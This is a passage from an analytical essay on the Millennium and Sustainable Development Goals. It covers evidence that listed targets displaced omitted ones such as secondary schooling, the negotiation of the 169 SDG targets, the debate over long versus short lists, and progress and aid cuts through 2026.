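Kenny and Sumner concluded that results improved modestly, even though aid had risen by roughly $50 billion a year between 2000 and 2009, about what earlier studies had estimated meeting the goals would cost. McArthur and Rasmussen recalculated the child mortality gap with revised data, weighting countries by births, and found it was about twice as large.

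Kenny and Sumner did not examine whether the goals harmed omitted outcomes, but they report that low-income countries spent about $41 per person on health and education, while aid for the two came to around $7.50. Most of any displacement in these services would therefore have to happen within national budgets, which aid statistics don't cover. Kenny and Sumner found no clear trend in the share of national income that governments spent on health or education. This makes a large shift into social services from the rest of the budget less likely, but a government could still have moved money from one kind of school to another.

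### A leader rewarded for primary schooling

The most direct test of displacement compares primary schooling, which had its own goal, with secondary schooling, which did not. *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) begins with a model of a political leader who wants to stay in office and keep as much of the budget as possible. The leader can please supporters with primary schools, secondary and higher education, or private payments. A challenger is always ready to make supporters a better offer, so the leader gives them just enough to keep them satisfied.

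In the model, the goals act as a reward for reaching a set level of primary schooling. The type of reward is unspecified and could be aid, praise or better standing at home.

A simplified example, without the private payments, shows the effect of the reward. Suppose the leader spends p on primary schools and h on secondary schools, and supporters stay loyal as long as √p + √h is at least 10. The cheapest way to keep them is to spend 25 on each, for a total of 50. Outsiders now offer a reward for spending at least 36 on primary schools. Since √36 is 6, √h only has to be 4, so the leader can cut spending on secondary schools from 25 to 16 and still keep the supporters. Total spending rises to 52, so the leader gains if the reward is worth more than 2.

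If the target is 25 or less, the leader already meets it and nothing changes. If it is 100, the leader has to spend an extra 50 and will ignore it unless the reward is at least that large. A target therefore changes behaviour only when it is above what the country already does but still worth reaching.

Bisbee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between limited resources, but in their mathematics the leader may have plenty of money, unlike the ministry with a budget of 100. Secondary schooling falls because the extra primary schools have already won some of the loyalty that secondary schools used to win. A larger reward would not protect secondary schooling, because the leader would keep the increase.

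The effect depends on how many people the leader has to please. A dictator who needs the support of a few generals can pay each of them privately. A leader who needs the support of half the population can't afford to do that, and provides public services instead. Suppose this second leader has to supply 12 points of satisfaction instead of 10, and so already spends 36 on each kind of school. The target of 36 then makes no difference. In the model, the list has no effect on secondary schooling above a certain level of accountability.

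Bisbee and colleagues give two less formal reasons to expect the same pattern. People in an open country already know much about their government's performance, so an international scorecard adds little. Elected governments also lose support when they take away services that voters want.

The model's prediction about the size of the cut is less clear. An unaccountable leader starts further from the target, which tends to make the cut in secondary schooling bigger. But such a leader also provides little secondary schooling to start with, so each further cut annoys supporters more. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that either effect could be larger.

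The model also leaves out the extra pupils who go on from primary to secondary school, though Bisbee and colleagues accept that they exist. This is partly why it predicts a fall in secondary schooling.

### What happened to enrolment

Bisbee and colleagues tested the model on enrolment figures for 1980–2010 from UNESCO, the UN's education agency. They combined secondary and higher education, dropped countries with fewer than ten years of data, and filled the remaining gaps with statistical estimates. Their manuscript reports a sample of 114 countries, but most of the analysis uses 4,950 yearly observations, which matches 165 countries over 30 years. Only the last of the tests below clearly uses 114.

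The raw averages give enrolment as a percentage of children of the official age. They can exceed 100% because some pupils are younger or older than that.

| Countries, by income per head in 2000 | Primary, before 2000 | Primary, from 2000 | Secondary and higher, before 2000 | Secondary and higher, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.1 | 102.6 | 58.7 | 72.2 |
| Up to $13,000 | 95.0 | 102.4 | 50.6 | 64.7 |
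| Up to $1,000 | 80.7 | 95.5 | 31.7 | 43.4 |

Secondary and higher enrolment rose in every group. Across all countries, the gap between primary and secondary enrolment narrowed by about 7 points. It widened only in the poorest group, from 49 to 52 points. So if the list held secondary schooling back, it did so by slowing its growth.

Bisbee and colleagues first checked whether each kind of enrolment grew faster from 2000, allowing for national income, aid, democracy and each country's existing trend. Primary enrolment grew faster. Secondary and higher enrolment showed no clear change once the researchers allowed for aid, and the estimate was slightly positive. This result fits poorly with the model, which predicts that secondary schooling falls wherever the list raises primary schooling.

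Bisbee and colleagues then estimated that the gap between primary and secondary enrolment was about 2 points wider from 2000 than it would otherwise have been. The figure was 4.4 points in countries that weren't democracies and close to zero in democracies. The estimate can be positive even though the raw gap narrowed, because it measures departures from each country's own trend. They point out that it can't show whether secondary enrolment was held back or primary enrolment surged. Governments that abolished primary school fees, for example, would widen the gap without taking anything from secondary schools.

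In their last test, Bisbee and colleagues used an error correction model, a method for two series that tend to move together. It assumes that each country has a long-run balance between primary and secondary enrolment, and that primary enrolment tends to drift back down if it gets too high for that balance. They estimated the balance in each country before and after 2000, and found that it had shifted towards primary. The shift was about three times as large in non-democracies as in democracies.

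This method can give misleading results when the two series don't really move together, and country-by-country checks supported the assumption that they do in only about half of the sample. Bisbee and colleagues reran the test on the countries that clearly passed and got similar results. That is reassuring, but the method still measures only the balance between the two kinds of schooling.

The evidence therefore suggests that secondary schooling was neglected relative to primary schooling, mainly in less accountable countries, but it does not establish that secondary enrolment fell. Bisbee and colleagues write at one point that it declined, which overstates their results. Elsewhere they say more carefully that secondary enrolment would have been higher without the goals, and only if one ignores the extra pupils who move up from primary school.

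The study's data stop in 2010, but a child who started a six-year primary course in 2001 would not have reached secondary school until about 2007. The data therefore include nearly all of the rise in primary enrolment but very little of the effect of those extra pupils on secondary schools. This delay may explain some of the imbalance the study finds.

Bisbee and colleagues say they are not making causal claims. They treat every country as exposed to the goals from 2000, a year before the list came out, so their analysis can't separate the effect of the list from that of other things that changed for all countries at once. Governments also renewed the Education for All agenda in April 2000, and several poor countries began to receive debt relief that year.

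Differences between countries are more informative, because a worldwide change would not obviously affect closed countries more than open ones. The measure of openness was an index of how much economic data a government publishes. The table shows whether openness and democracy weakened each effect.

| Effect | Openness | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in primary enrolment | Weakened it | Weakened it only when tested without openness |
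| Wider gap between primary and secondary | Weakened it only when tested without democracy | Weakened it |
| Long-run balance shifting to primary | Weakened it | Weakened it only when tested without openness |

Some form of accountability weakens the effect every time, but not always the same form. Bisbee and colleagues put more trust in openness, but the openness index is based on how often countries fail to report their data. The effect is strongest in the least open countries, where the figures are probably worst, because these countries are likely to have the most gaps in their data and a government that publishes little can exaggerate its enrolment without much risk.

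Even if the pattern is real, accountability does not fix the list's side effects. Under accountable governments, secondary schooling fell less far behind primary mainly because those governments responded less to the list. The countries that neglected secondary schooling most were also those where the goals helped primary schooling most, and many of them had started furthest from the primary schooling goal.

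Bisbee and colleagues do not say whether the shift was harmful. A government without elections may have been spending on secondary schools and universities for the children of a small elite. Moving some of that money to village primary schools could be an improvement.

The evidence of substitution is stronger inside individual schools. Bisbee and colleagues cite research by Fuller and Ladd on the No Child Left Behind law in the United States, which judged schools by test results in certain grades. Elementary schools responded by moving better teachers out of the younger grades, where the tests didn't count, so the younger children lost the good teachers that the older children gained.

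### Whether aid was the channel

Bisbee and colleagues tested whether donors had caused the shift towards primary schooling. If so, donors could correct it by changing what they funded. The researchers first checked whether aid rose after 2000, especially for countries with low primary enrolment, and then whether countries that received more aid enrolled more children. Multiplying the two results gives an estimate of how much of the rise in enrolment came through aid.

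Aid for primary education rose, and it rose most for countries with low enrolment. Thiele and colleagues found that donors did not favour such countries in 2002–2004, but this more encouraging finding may differ because it covers more years. Still, the aid explained only a small fraction of the rise in enrolment, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

This is unsurprising given the amounts involved. In the poorest countries, aid for primary education nearly doubled, from $0.66 to $1.27 per person a year, but remained tiny next to what governments spent themselves.

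If the goals didn't work mainly through money from abroad, they may have worked through pressure or a change of outlook. Bisbee and colleagues mention Alice Evans's research in Zambia, which found that the maternal health goal worked mainly by changing what officials thought was expected of them. Donors could not undo that kind of influence just by funding secondary schools.

### Omitted health outcomes

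Health should offer a similar comparison, because the list covered deaths among children under five but not stillbirths. Newborn deaths fall in between, because they counted towards the under-five total but had no target of their own. A government could therefore meet the under-five target by preventing deaths among older infants and toddlers.

During these years, newborn deaths fell more slowly than deaths among older infants and young children, and stillbirths fell more slowly still. Critics of the list would expect this order, but so would doctors. McArthur and Rasmussen note that basic vaccination can bring down very high child mortality, while reducing it further once it is low probably takes more sophisticated care for newborns. To blame the list, one would have to show that the gap grew after 2001 by more than this difference in difficulty explains.

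The goals could also have helped, because good care during labour protects the mother, the newborn and the unborn child, and the list tracked the share of births with a skilled attendant. But according to Kenny and Sumner, that share rose by only about six percentage points in low-income countries between 2000 and 2008. Vaccination rates in the same countries had stagnated in the 1990s and then climbed noticeably, with a large new fund to pay for vaccines. Both were on the list, but governments and donors seem to have put less into skilled attendance, which was harder to provide.

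Heart disease, cancer, diabetes and other non-communicable diseases were missing from the list, and their death counts are particularly easy to misread. A child who doesn't die of measles may live long enough to die of heart disease, so success on the listed goals would eventually raise the number of deaths from omitted diseases, even if nobody neglected them. Death rates at a given age would be a better measure of neglect, and the share of nurses, clinics and health budgets going to these diseases would be better still.

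Friedman also tested indicators that were not on the list, and progress on nearly all of them neither sped up nor slowed down between 1992 and 2008. If the goals had caused widespread damage elsewhere, progress on some of these should have slowed. But Friedman chose indicators that had enough data and that the goals were unlikely to affect directly. This makes them a sensible comparison for judging whether listed outcomes sped up, but poorly suited to detecting displacement, which is most likely in services that share a budget or a clinic with work on a listed outcome.

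## How the Sustainable Development Goals tried to fix the omissions

In September 2015, governments replaced the Millennium Development Goals with 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which run from 2016 to 2030 and have 169 targets. The new list includes most of the subjects that critics said the old one neglected. It is also eight times as long, and new critics questioned how 169 targets could all be priorities.

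### What the UN thought was missing

Work on a successor began in 2010, when a UN summit on the MDGs asked the Secretary-General to recommend what should follow them. The next year he set up the UN System Task Team, made up of experts from more than 50 UN bodies and other international organisations. The team's *Realizing the Future We Want for All* (2012) praised the MDGs as a small set of concrete goals that had rallied support. It then listed the subjects they had not dealt with adequately: employment, violence against women, inequality, non-communicable diseases, governance and about ten others. The others included biodiversity and reproductive health, although the UN had added targets for both in 2007.

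The team still wanted the next list to be short. It warned against "overloading" the agenda, attributed the MDGs' success to their clarity and brevity, and said that keeping it simple would require "tough choices". It did not make those choices, saying it was too early to discuss precise goals.

The experts also saw why it would be difficult to keep the list short. Critics blamed many of the MDGs' faults on the small group that had drafted them. The experts accepted that wider consultation might have prevented some of those faults, but said it might also have made it harder to agree on a focused set of measurable targets. Over the next three years, wider consultation did make this harder.

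### Thirty seats and 300 targets

The idea of sustainable development goals came from outside the task team. Colombia had written a concept paper for them, which Caballero reprints in a history of the negotiations. Governments took up the idea in June 2012 at Rio+20, a UN conference held in Rio de Janeiro twenty years after the environment conference there. They asked for goals that were "limited in number" and "concise and easy to communicate", and created an open working group to propose them. The group had 30 seats, which 70 governments ended up sharing, with Iran, Japan and Nepal, for example, sharing one.

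*13th Session of the UN General Assembly's (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2014) records how the number of targets changed during the talks. The working group spent its first eight sessions, from March 2013 to February 2014, hearing 80 experts on more than 58 issues. When it turned to targets that spring, governments and outside groups proposed more than 300. The chairs, the Kenyan and Hungarian ambassadors, cut these to about 150, but their next draft had 212, and the group settled on 169 in July.

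The list stayed long because a delegation that got its subject included had a success to report at home, while everyone shared the resulting small loss of attention to everything else.

The disappointing record of the old Goal 8, on the duties of rich countries, also made the list longer. Of the 169 targets, 62 concern "means of implementation", such as money, technology and trade. Rich countries wanted to keep these in a single goal. Developing countries argued that Goal 8 had gone largely unfulfilled and insisted that every goal include some. They succeeded, but the commitments were weaker than they had asked for.

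The last reading of the proposed goals ran from noon on a Friday until 3:45 the next morning. Smaller groups had failed to agree on peace and governance or on reproductive rights, so the chairs presented their own text and asked governments not to reopen it. Japan complained that the result was not "tweetable". Benin, speaking for the least developed countries, defended the number of goals because it allowed them to highlight the world's major challenges. Britain feared that the compromise would collapse if anyone reopened it, and hardly anyone did. The UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015) kept all 17 goals and the same number of targets.

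### Where the omissions went

The table matches the main gaps in the MDGs with the new goals and targets, using the text of the resolution in The World and Japan Database (2015).

| Missing or too narrow in the MDGs | What the SDGs have |
|---|---|
| Inequality | Goal 10, including faster income growth for the poorest 40 per cent than for the country as a whole |
| Governance, justice and peace | Goal 16 |
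| Secondary schooling and learning | Target 4.1: all children complete free, good-quality primary and secondary school and learn something useful |
| Newborn deaths | Target 3.2: no more than 12 per 1,000 live births in any country |
| Non-communicable diseases | Target 3.4: a third fewer premature deaths |
| Reproductive health | Targets 3.7 and 5.6: universal access to services, and reproductive rights |
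| Violence against women | Target 5.2: end it |
| Stunting, wasting and small farms | Targets 2.2 and 2.3: end all malnutrition; double small producers' incomes |
| Roads, power and industry | Goals 7 and 9 |
| New slums | Target 11.1: adequate, safe and affordable housing for everyone |

Target 3.2, one of the better fixes, limits deaths under five to 25 per 1,000 births and sets a separate limit for newborns, so a government can no longer meet it by saving only older infants and toddlers. But it leaves out stillbirths, as the MDGs did. Even with 169 targets, the SDGs left out goals that several governments wanted. Cuba wanted separate goals for culture and for population, and Uruguay wanted one on non-discrimination.

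The inequality target has a different kind of omission, because a country can meet it while the income gap between its richest and poorest people widens. Suppose the poorest 40 per cent of a country earn 20 in total, the next 50 per cent earn 50, and the richest tenth earn 30. The poorest group's income then grows by 10 per cent to 22, the middle group's stays at 50, and the richest group's grows by 20 per cent to 36. Total income has grown by 8 per cent, so the country has met the target because the poorest group's income grew faster than the average. But the difference between the richest and poorest groups' incomes has risen from 10 to 14.

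Some of the additions are also vague. In the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open Working Group of the General Assembly* (2014), at least six targets had a blank where a number should go. One was to increase the supply of qualified teachers by "[x] per cent". Governments had a year to fill in these six blanks, and each time they wrote "substantially" or "substantial" instead. The 2007 biodiversity target was vague in the same way.

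The 169 targets contain more than 169 demands, because drafters often combined several in one target. Target 4.1 alone requires that schooling be free, fair and good, that it continue through secondary school, and that children learn from it.

### Goals for every country, figures for every group

The MDGs mostly set targets for poor countries to meet and rich countries to fund. The task team wanted to move away from this donor-recipient relationship. The SDGs apply to every country, so the goals on poverty and inequality are meant for Germany as well as Ghana.

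Making the goals universal increased the burden on the countries that started furthest behind. The task team noted that the MDGs' proportional targets were already harder on these countries, and cited William Easterly, an economist who had argued that the goals were unfair to Africa. Target 3.2 replaces the old proportional cut in child deaths with a fixed level. A country with 150 child deaths per 1,000 births had to reach 50 to meet the old two-thirds target, but has to reach 25 to meet the new one, a cut of 83 per cent. A country with 30 deaths per 1,000 births needs a cut of only 17 per cent.

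The Sustainable Development Goals let each government set its own national targets, "guided by the global level of ambition". This answers Vandemoortele's objection to applying the MDG targets country by country, but it also lets governments choose easy targets. Each country leads its own progress review, which is voluntary, and the working group deleted a proposed target on monitoring and reporting.

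Some countries had already adapted the MDGs. Kenny and Sumner cite a UN survey in which 25 of 30 countries had done so, but point out that the survey covered only countries that already had some national process for the goals. The adaptations can also be minor, as they were in Cambodia and Malawi.

Target 17.18 calls for data broken down by income, gender, age, race, ethnicity, migratory status, disability and location, so that averages don't hide neglected people. The MDG annex had recommended something similar "where relevant". The new target is firmer, but it covers only the supply of data, with a 2020 deadline for helping poor countries produce them. During the negotiations, some delegates proposed stating that a target should be met by every income and social group. The final declaration says only that governments "wish to see" this. A government whose poorest citizens fall behind will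 therefore have better data on the problem, but it can still report progress based on the average.

### Criteria for targets and indicators

While the working group was meeting, *Lessons for Setting Targets and Selecting Indicators*, by Fukuda-Parr and Yamin, drew advice from the Power of Numbers case studies. The Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR) recommended this advice to the negotiators in *Power of Numbers initiative offers important insights for post-2015 agenda*. CESR was hardly neutral, because Yamin chaired its board and Fukuda-Parr sat on it.

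Their main argument is that a good target for one purpose can be a bad one for another. They distinguish four uses.

| | Publicity | Tracking progress | Holding governments to human rights duties | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Simple and memorable | A few measures that stand for broader aims | A few measures that stand for broader aims | Broad and comprehensive |
| Ambition | High | Realistic | High but realistic | Realistic |
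| Form | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers and qualitative aims | Numbers and qualitative aims |
| Focus | Outcomes | Outcomes | Outcomes, laws and effort, such as budgets | Outcomes, institutions and reforms |
| Data | Already available | Available, or worth starting to collect | Frequent enough to judge a particular government | Available, or worth starting to collect |

Fukuda-Parr and Yamin thought the MDGs met the criteria for publicity, and that problems began when governments and agencies used them for planning. They also wanted people to stop leaving subjects out because data was missing. The MDG drafters had rejected "decent work" as too vague and "democratic governance" as impossible to measure, and the two say that dropping social priorities for such reasons is distorting.

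The SDGs match Fukuda-Parr and Yamin's advice on data, since governments adopted several targets while admitting that these had no baseline, meaning a starting figure to measure progress from. The goals also overlap with their other advice. Goal 8 has decent work in its title, and Goal 16 calls for "effective, accountable and inclusive" institutions, though it does not use the word "democratic". Besides targets for outcomes, the list has targets for laws and policies, such as repealing discriminatory laws. Other people were giving similar advice, so this overlap doesn't show that Fukuda-Parr and Yamin persuaded anyone.

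Two of their criteria were less well met. They wanted realistic targets for planning and monitoring, but governments promised in the SDGs to end poverty, hunger and all violence against women by 2030 or sooner. They also wanted different tools for different uses, but governments again adopted a single list for all four. The previous goals were a good slogan but a poor plan. The new list is closer to the reverse, since it resembles their column for planning more than the one for publicity.

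A separate group of experts from national statistical offices and international agencies was responsible for the indicators. The group had until March 2016, six months after leaders had adopted the targets, to get a framework approved by the UN Statistical Commission. In 2015, politicians chose the targets first and statisticians then had to find ways to measure them, whereas in 2001 a target usually needed an agreed indicator and robust data to get onto the list.

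Statisticians can narrow a target after governments have agreed on it. For example, if an indicator for target 4.1 counted only children who finish school, it would bring back the old neglect of learning. Leaders told the experts to preserve the "political balance" and ambition of the targets, but that instruction is difficult to enforce.

The task team had suggested interim targets and reviews, perhaps every five years, at which governments could check progress and adjust the long-term goals. The resolution provides for a high-level forum on progress every four years but sets no date for revising the goals or targets. Only the indicators were later scheduled for review, in 2020 and 2025.

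### The case for a long list

Advocates of a longer list argued that governments and donors would neglect whatever it left out. They could point to secondary schooling, which lagged behind primary schooling in less accountable countries and on which donors had barely invested in data. Omissions could also take years to fix. Reproductive health got a target only after about six years, and a subject left off the list in 2015 might have had to wait until 2030.

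Their other main argument was that the goals depend on one another. The General Assembly calls them "integrated and indivisible". A midwife can do little for a woman who needs surgery unless there is a hospital with electricity and a road to it. In such cases, spending more on the listed service alone soon stops helping, and a plan that includes the hospital and the road will save more lives for the same money. The task team similarly complained that MDG programmes had ignored how progress on one goal could help another.

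This is a strong argument for planning these things together but a weaker one for listing them all. A government that wants fewer mothers to die has a reason to build the road whether or not roads are listed. Vandemoortele had defended the short list on these grounds. The advocates' best counterexample is family planning, which kept losing share even though it helped with two listed goals. But most of that loss came before the MDGs existed, so it is weak evidence of the list's effect.

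Interdependence also doesn't tell a finance minister what to fund first, and "indivisible" seems to rule out the question.

The advocates had better evidence that omitted subjects were neglected relative to listed ones than that those subjects lost effort in absolute terms. Donors kept naming human rights and peace as core priorities although the MDGs covered neither. Kenny and Sumner note that war deaths and major civil conflicts declined in the 2000s, but they conclude only that leaving civil conflict off the list did not itself cause conflict. Still, an omitted subject can do well for reasons unrelated to the list.

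### The case for a short list

Charles Kenny, Easterly and the Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank that ranks policies by how much good each dollar does, all objected that having 169 priorities is the same as having none. A list helps a minister only if it shows what should come first. If every department can find its own work on the list and cite the list in its budget request, the list doesn't help the minister choose between them. On this view, a few targets with very high returns would do more good than a complete list.

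These critics had some good evidence from the MDG years. Donors strongly supported only a few of the 21 MDG targets. Water's share of aid fell even though it had a target, and the employment target had little effect. If 21 targets were more than donors would act on, most of the SDGs' 169 were likely to be ignored. The critics could also cite HIV treatment, which had one clear indicator and succeeded, though sanitation also had a simple indicator and did badly.

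Brevity did help people talk about the goals. Kenny and Sumner counted phrases in scanned English-language books and found that by 2006 "Millennium Development Goals" had overtaken "Human Development Index", an older UN measure of progress. Yet "child mortality", "maternal mortality" and "school completion" had become no more common, so the list seems to have drawn more attention to itself than to its contents, at least in books.

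According to surveys that Kenny and Sumner cite, only 5 per cent of Americans, 6 per cent of Chinese people and a quarter of Norwegians had heard of the MDGs. This weakens Japan's complaint, because the MDGs were short enough to tweet and most people still had not heard of them. The critics' case is therefore stronger for officials, who have to divide money and time, than for the public.

### What each addition costs the others

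The dispute reflects a trade-off, which the earlier example of a ministry with a budget of 100 can illustrate. Suppose the ministry now funds ten equally valuable services, again with square-root returns. Without a list, each service gets 10. With a list, the ministry counts the value of each listed service double, so a listed service gets four times as much as an omitted one.

That assumes each listed service keeps its full extra weight however long the list becomes. If attention is fixed, the listed services share the extra weight. A single listed service still counts double, but two count 1.5 times each and five count 1.2 times each. The table shows both versions.

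| Services on the list | Full weight: each listed | Full weight: each omitted | Shared weight: each listed | Shared weight: each omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8 | 7.7 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | – | 10.0 | – |

In both versions, adding a service to the list takes money from the services already on it. Once all ten are listed, each gets 10 again, as if there were no list, which illustrates the critics' point.

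The versions differ on what happens to a service left off the list. If each listed service keeps its full weight, being left out gets worse as the list grows, and the last omitted service gets only 2.7. Advocates would then be right to fight for a place, though each success would leave the remaining omitted services worse off. If the listed services share the weight, the last omitted service gets 8.3 and loses little, but being listed also brings little benefit. A list of 169 targets therefore can't be too long to influence anybody and also do serious harm to whatever it omits.

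The example makes lists look worse than they are in one respect, because it assumes the ministry had the balance right to begin with. Suppose instead that the ministry gives one of the ten services half the weight it deserves, so that service gets 2.7 and the others get 10.8 each. Listing only the neglected service, at double weight, brings all ten to 10. If the list covers all ten at double weight, their relative weights don't change and the neglected service still gets 2.7. A list can therefore correct neglect only if it leaves out things that are already getting enough.

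New targets may bring their own supporters and money, so advocates can argue that attention isn't fixed. But the large HIV funds existed before HIV treatment became a target, and most of the subjects added in 2015 had no comparable funds. Health ministers also have no more time when there are more targets.

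## How governments have used the longer list since 2016

Governments declared the 17 Sustainable Development Goals "indivisible" in 2015, and then had to decide which ones to work on first. Adding subjects to the list that year may therefore not have ended their neglect, because a listed subject can still get very little money or attention.

### Which goals governments favour

Forestier and Kim (2020), in *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, examined whether 19 countries favoured some goals over others in their Voluntary National Reviews, the progress reports that governments write for the UN. They found a ranking that nobody had agreed to, which GLOBALGOALS's *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020) calls a "de facto goal hierarchy".

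In the master's thesis behind the study, *Prioritisation of SDGs* (2019), Forestier suggests two ways governments can come to favour some goals over others. A government that gets little guidance may pick the goals that match concerns it already has, in which case the list has changed little. One that gets plenty of guidance may follow the preferences of the UN and other international organisations, which can be just as selective. In that case, the list's promoters are helping to create the neglect of the other goals.

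The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* covers more countries with a simpler method. The committee counted how many of 45 national reviews addressed each goal.

| Goals | Reviews addressing each (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Health; education; gender equality; peace and institutions | 44 |
| Decent work | 43 |
| Poverty; energy; global partnership | 42 |
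| Hunger; industry and infrastructure; cities | 41 |
| Water and sanitation; inequality | 40 |
| Climate; life on land | 39 |
| Responsible consumption and production | 37 |
| Oceans | 33 |

The six goals that government reports cover least are inequality and the five environmental goals. Oceans may come last partly because some countries have no coast. The other gaps are small, but a government can easily add a paragraph about a goal to a report, so these counts probably understate how selective governments are. Nearly every national strategy endorsed the earlier Millennium Development Goals, but far fewer had action plans for all of them.

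Of the subjects that the MDGs had omitted or treated narrowly, governance and the wider gender agenda are now among the goals that governments write about most, while inequality is among those they write about least. In the 35 reviews where the committee also looked at individual targets, those on support for the least developed countries and on developing countries' say in international institutions were among the least reported. These targets depend heavily on rich countries, as the old Goal 8 did, and the longer list does not seem to have made them harder to ignore.

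### Much talk and little money

The broadest evidence on what the goals changed comes from a 2022 review of more than 3,000 studies. Its 61 contributors looked for changes in how people talk about development, in laws and policies, and in institutions such as ministries and committees. They found that the goals had mainly affected talk. By then 176 countries had presented national reviews, and ministries, cities and companies all used the language of the goals. But reforms of laws and institutions were isolated, and the contributors found little evidence that governments had moved substantial amounts of money.

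Governments tended to act on the goals that supported what they were already doing. Paraguay, for example, adopted its national plan for 2030 a year before the SDGs and never merged the two. Four years after the SDGs, South Africa adopted an energy plan in which coal would still supply 59 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030.

Many of the underlying studies assumed that when a policy moved into line with the goals after 2015, the goals had caused the change. This assumption exaggerates the list's effect, yet the contributors still found little effect. But they had the least data on the poorest countries, where progress on child deaths and primary schooling sped up most under the MDGs. They also covered only studies published up to April 2021, too early to capture most of the pandemic's effects.

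The goals had a much clearer effect on statistics. According to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), the SDG database covered 115 indicators in 2016 and 233 in 2026, and grew from about 330,000 records to 3.2 million. Nearly 40 per cent of the indicators had no internationally agreed method at the start, and now all have one. The UN is describing its own success, but the figures support Langford and Winkler's argument that listing an outcome can get people to measure it. Donors also raised funding for statistics in developing countries to $1.14 billion by 2023, 57 per cent more than in 2015.

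### Progress by 2026

The UN could assess 139 of the 169 targets in 2026. The numbers of targets below are approximate because the UN publishes rounded percentages.

| Assessment | Share of the 139 | Number of targets | Share of all 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track or met | 15% | 21 | 12% |
| Moderate progress | 21% | 29 | 17% |
| Marginal progress | 32% | 44 | 26% |
| Stagnation | 17% | 24 | 14% |
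| Worse than in 2015 | 15% | 21 | 12% |
| Too little data | – | 30 | 18% |

The UN reports that 36 per cent of the targets are on track or making moderate progress. This is generous, because the UN defines moderate progress as progress that needs to speed up. In *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), the UN-backed Sustainable Development Solutions Network separately projects that the world will meet 16 per cent of the targets.

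Xinhua's *UN report shows insufficient progress on SDGs* (2025) put the UN's headline figure at 35 per cent that year and reported that 18 per cent of targets had gone backwards. The slight improvement since then may not mean much, because statisticians keep revising the data. For example, the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) puts undernourishment at 8.2 per cent of the world's population in 2024, up from 7.7 per cent in 2015. The other UN report from the same year puts it at 7.8 per cent in 2025, down from 8.0 per cent in 2015. Compared with the old 2015 figure of 7.7 per cent, the 2025 figure would have been a rise.

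Narrowing may also have continued under the longer list. The two original MDG indicators for maternal health are still in use. Skilled health workers attended 80 per cent of births in 2015 and 87 per cent in 2025, and the United Nations expects the world to reach the 90 per cent target. Maternal mortality, which skilled attendance is meant to reduce, fell only from 228 to 197 deaths per 100,000 births between 2015 and 2023, and would have to fall by 14.8 per cent a year to reach the target of 70. We would expect this pattern if governments trained birth attendants but neglected emergency care, although the mortality target was also much harder to meet.

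Target 3.2 now sets a separate limit for newborn deaths, but the newborn death rate has still fallen slightly more slowly than the rate for older children. The newborn rate fell by 11 per cent between 2015 and 2024, while the UN's figures imply a fall of about 15 per cent in the death rate for children between one month and five years old.

Results in Asia and the Pacific follow much the same pattern as the national reviews. Scoop's *88% Of Sustainable Development Targets Will Not Be Met In Asia* (2026) reports that the region will miss 103 of its 117 measurable targets at the current pace. It describes progress on health and poverty, but severe environmental decline and widening inequality. This is consistent with governments neglecting the environment and inequality goals, but the environment could also be deteriorating faster than anyone can repair it.

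### Whether unmeasured targets do worse

Nobody can check directly whether the 30 targets without enough data are doing worse than the others. Depending on how many of those 30 are on track, the share of all 169 targets on track could be anywhere from 12 to 30 per cent.

An indirect approach is to compare goals that have good data with goals that don't. Trend data are plentiful for health, water, energy and the global partnership, but fewer than a third of indicators have enough for gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice. The United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) also reports that no gender equality target is on track, which suggests that poorly measured goals make poor progress.

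The comparison is weak, though, because the judgment on gender equality can only come from the targets that have data, and some well-measured outcomes are also doing badly. Malaria incidence, for instance, rose from about 59 to 64 cases per 1,000 people at risk between 2015 and 2024.

Neglect could also be the reason the data are missing. *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), by the expert group in charge of the indicators (IAEG-SDGs), attributes the gaps to missing surveys and records, legal obstacles, politically sensitive subjects and low priority. Only low priority is clearly neglect. A country may have no figures on violence against women because it can't afford a survey or because its government prefers not to know.

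Governments can discuss a goal for years without being able to show whether anything has improved. In 2020, 44 of the 45 national reviews discussed gender equality and 44 discussed peace and institutions, although these are two of the goals with the least data. One of the indicators for ending violence against women still had no data from any country in November 2024, nine years after governments adopted the target.

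### What the aid cuts change

Aid fell by 6.1 per cent in 2024 and by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record. This left it about 28 per cent lower than in 2023, and the United Nations expects further cuts in 2026.

The progress figures don't yet show most of the harm from these cuts. The latest worldwide estimates are from 2023 for maternal mortality and 2024 for child deaths, so the record cut of 2025 can't explain poor progress on either. The 2026 assessment probably makes the current situation look better than it is.

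The cuts also force donors to choose among goals on the list. In 2024, grants aimed at reducing poverty fell by 8.7 per cent to $19.1 billion. Aid for basic health fell by $1.5 billion, food assistance by 11 per cent and aid for education by 9 per cent, while aid for water and sanitation rose by 7 per cent. All of these are on the list, so the list can't explain the difference. Health aid fell partly because a surge during the pandemic ended.

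Cuts to statistics will make the rest of the damage harder to see. The number of countries with fully funded national statistical plans fell from 95 to 80 in one year, and statistical offices in poorer countries report cuts to household surveys and administrative records. If a country cancels its health survey in the same year that its clinics close, the closures may never show up in the UN's figures.

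### How the experts change the indicators

The UN Statistical Commission, in which governments oversee international statistics, created the expert group in March 2015. Its members are national statistical offices, while UN agencies and campaigners attend as observers. For each indicator, an international organisation called the custodian develops the method and collects the figures.

The experts may change an indicator but not a goal or target, because governments agreed on the targets as a political bargain. Target 15.9, for example, commits governments to include biodiversity in their planning by 2020. In 2024, the experts proposed updating its indicator to follow a newer biodiversity agreement, but the target still has its 2020 deadline.

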